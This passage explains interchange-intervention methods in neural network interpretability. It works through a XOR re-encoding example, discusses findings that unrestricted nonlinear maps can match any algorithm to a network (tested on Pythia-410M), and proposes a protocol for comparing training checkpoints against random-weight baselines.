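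A failed exchange may only mean that the researcher swapped the wrong part. For example, a network's later layers might output a, with a = b = 0 in the base input and a = b = 1 in the source input. Early in training, the network stores (a, b), which is (0, 0) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (1, 0), and the output changes to 1 as predicted. Later in training, the network stores (a XOR b, b), which is (0, 0) for the base and (0, 1) for the source. The first numbers are now equal, so swapping them changes nothing and the test fails, even though the network still uses a.

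We can fix this by translating before swapping. We convert each stored pair (c, b) into (c XOR b, b), which is (a, b), and swap the first number, which gives (1, 0). Converting back also gives (1, 0), from which the late network computes a = 1 XOR 0 = 1, so the swap now succeeds. In real networks nobody knows the right translation in advance, so researchers train an invertible map to make the swaps produce the predicted answers, then test it on new pairs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory for features spread over many neurons, and most applications restrict the map to rotations or similar linear changes.

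### When the map can be anything

A nonlinear map would seem to be the ideal tool for detecting re-encoding. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it can succeed too easily. If there is no restriction on the map, then any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task, under a few conditions:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs,
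- every layer gives different inputs different states,
- every layer has states that lead to each possible output, and
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order.

Because each state identifies its input, the map can in effect look up which input produced it, then send each swapped state to one that makes the network give the required answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm itself, whether or not the network does anything similar.

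Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The variable they exchanged was the order of the names. Pythia-410M starts to solve the task at about step 3,000 of training. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model.

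The flexible map has the same weakness as mutual information under the injectivity theorem, because it gives almost the same result before and after training. A researcher using it to study a falling probe curve might find the property "in use" at every checkpoint and learn nothing about the network. The linear map's result does change during training, but a fall could again come from a change of format. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. They tentatively prefer the linear map because its accuracy tracks the model's, but they cannot justify this formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task.

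One reply is to require the map to generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds on this distinction between maps that generalise and maps that don't. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. But it argues that an explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, which an artificial map is unlikely to do. The paper treats this as a partial reason to prefer linear maps, but allows that some networks may need more complex ones.

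Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. A more expressive map even made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such an imitation does not prove that the real feature is absent, because the network might encode it nonlinearly.

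One reasonable way to compare checkpoints is to train maps of the same size at each one, score them on names or words absent from their training data, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If a nonlinear map passes at the late checkpoint and fails on the random network, that would be good evidence that the late model still uses the property in a new format. If it fails on both the late checkpoint and the random network, the property may be gone or unused, or the map may have been too weak to find it.
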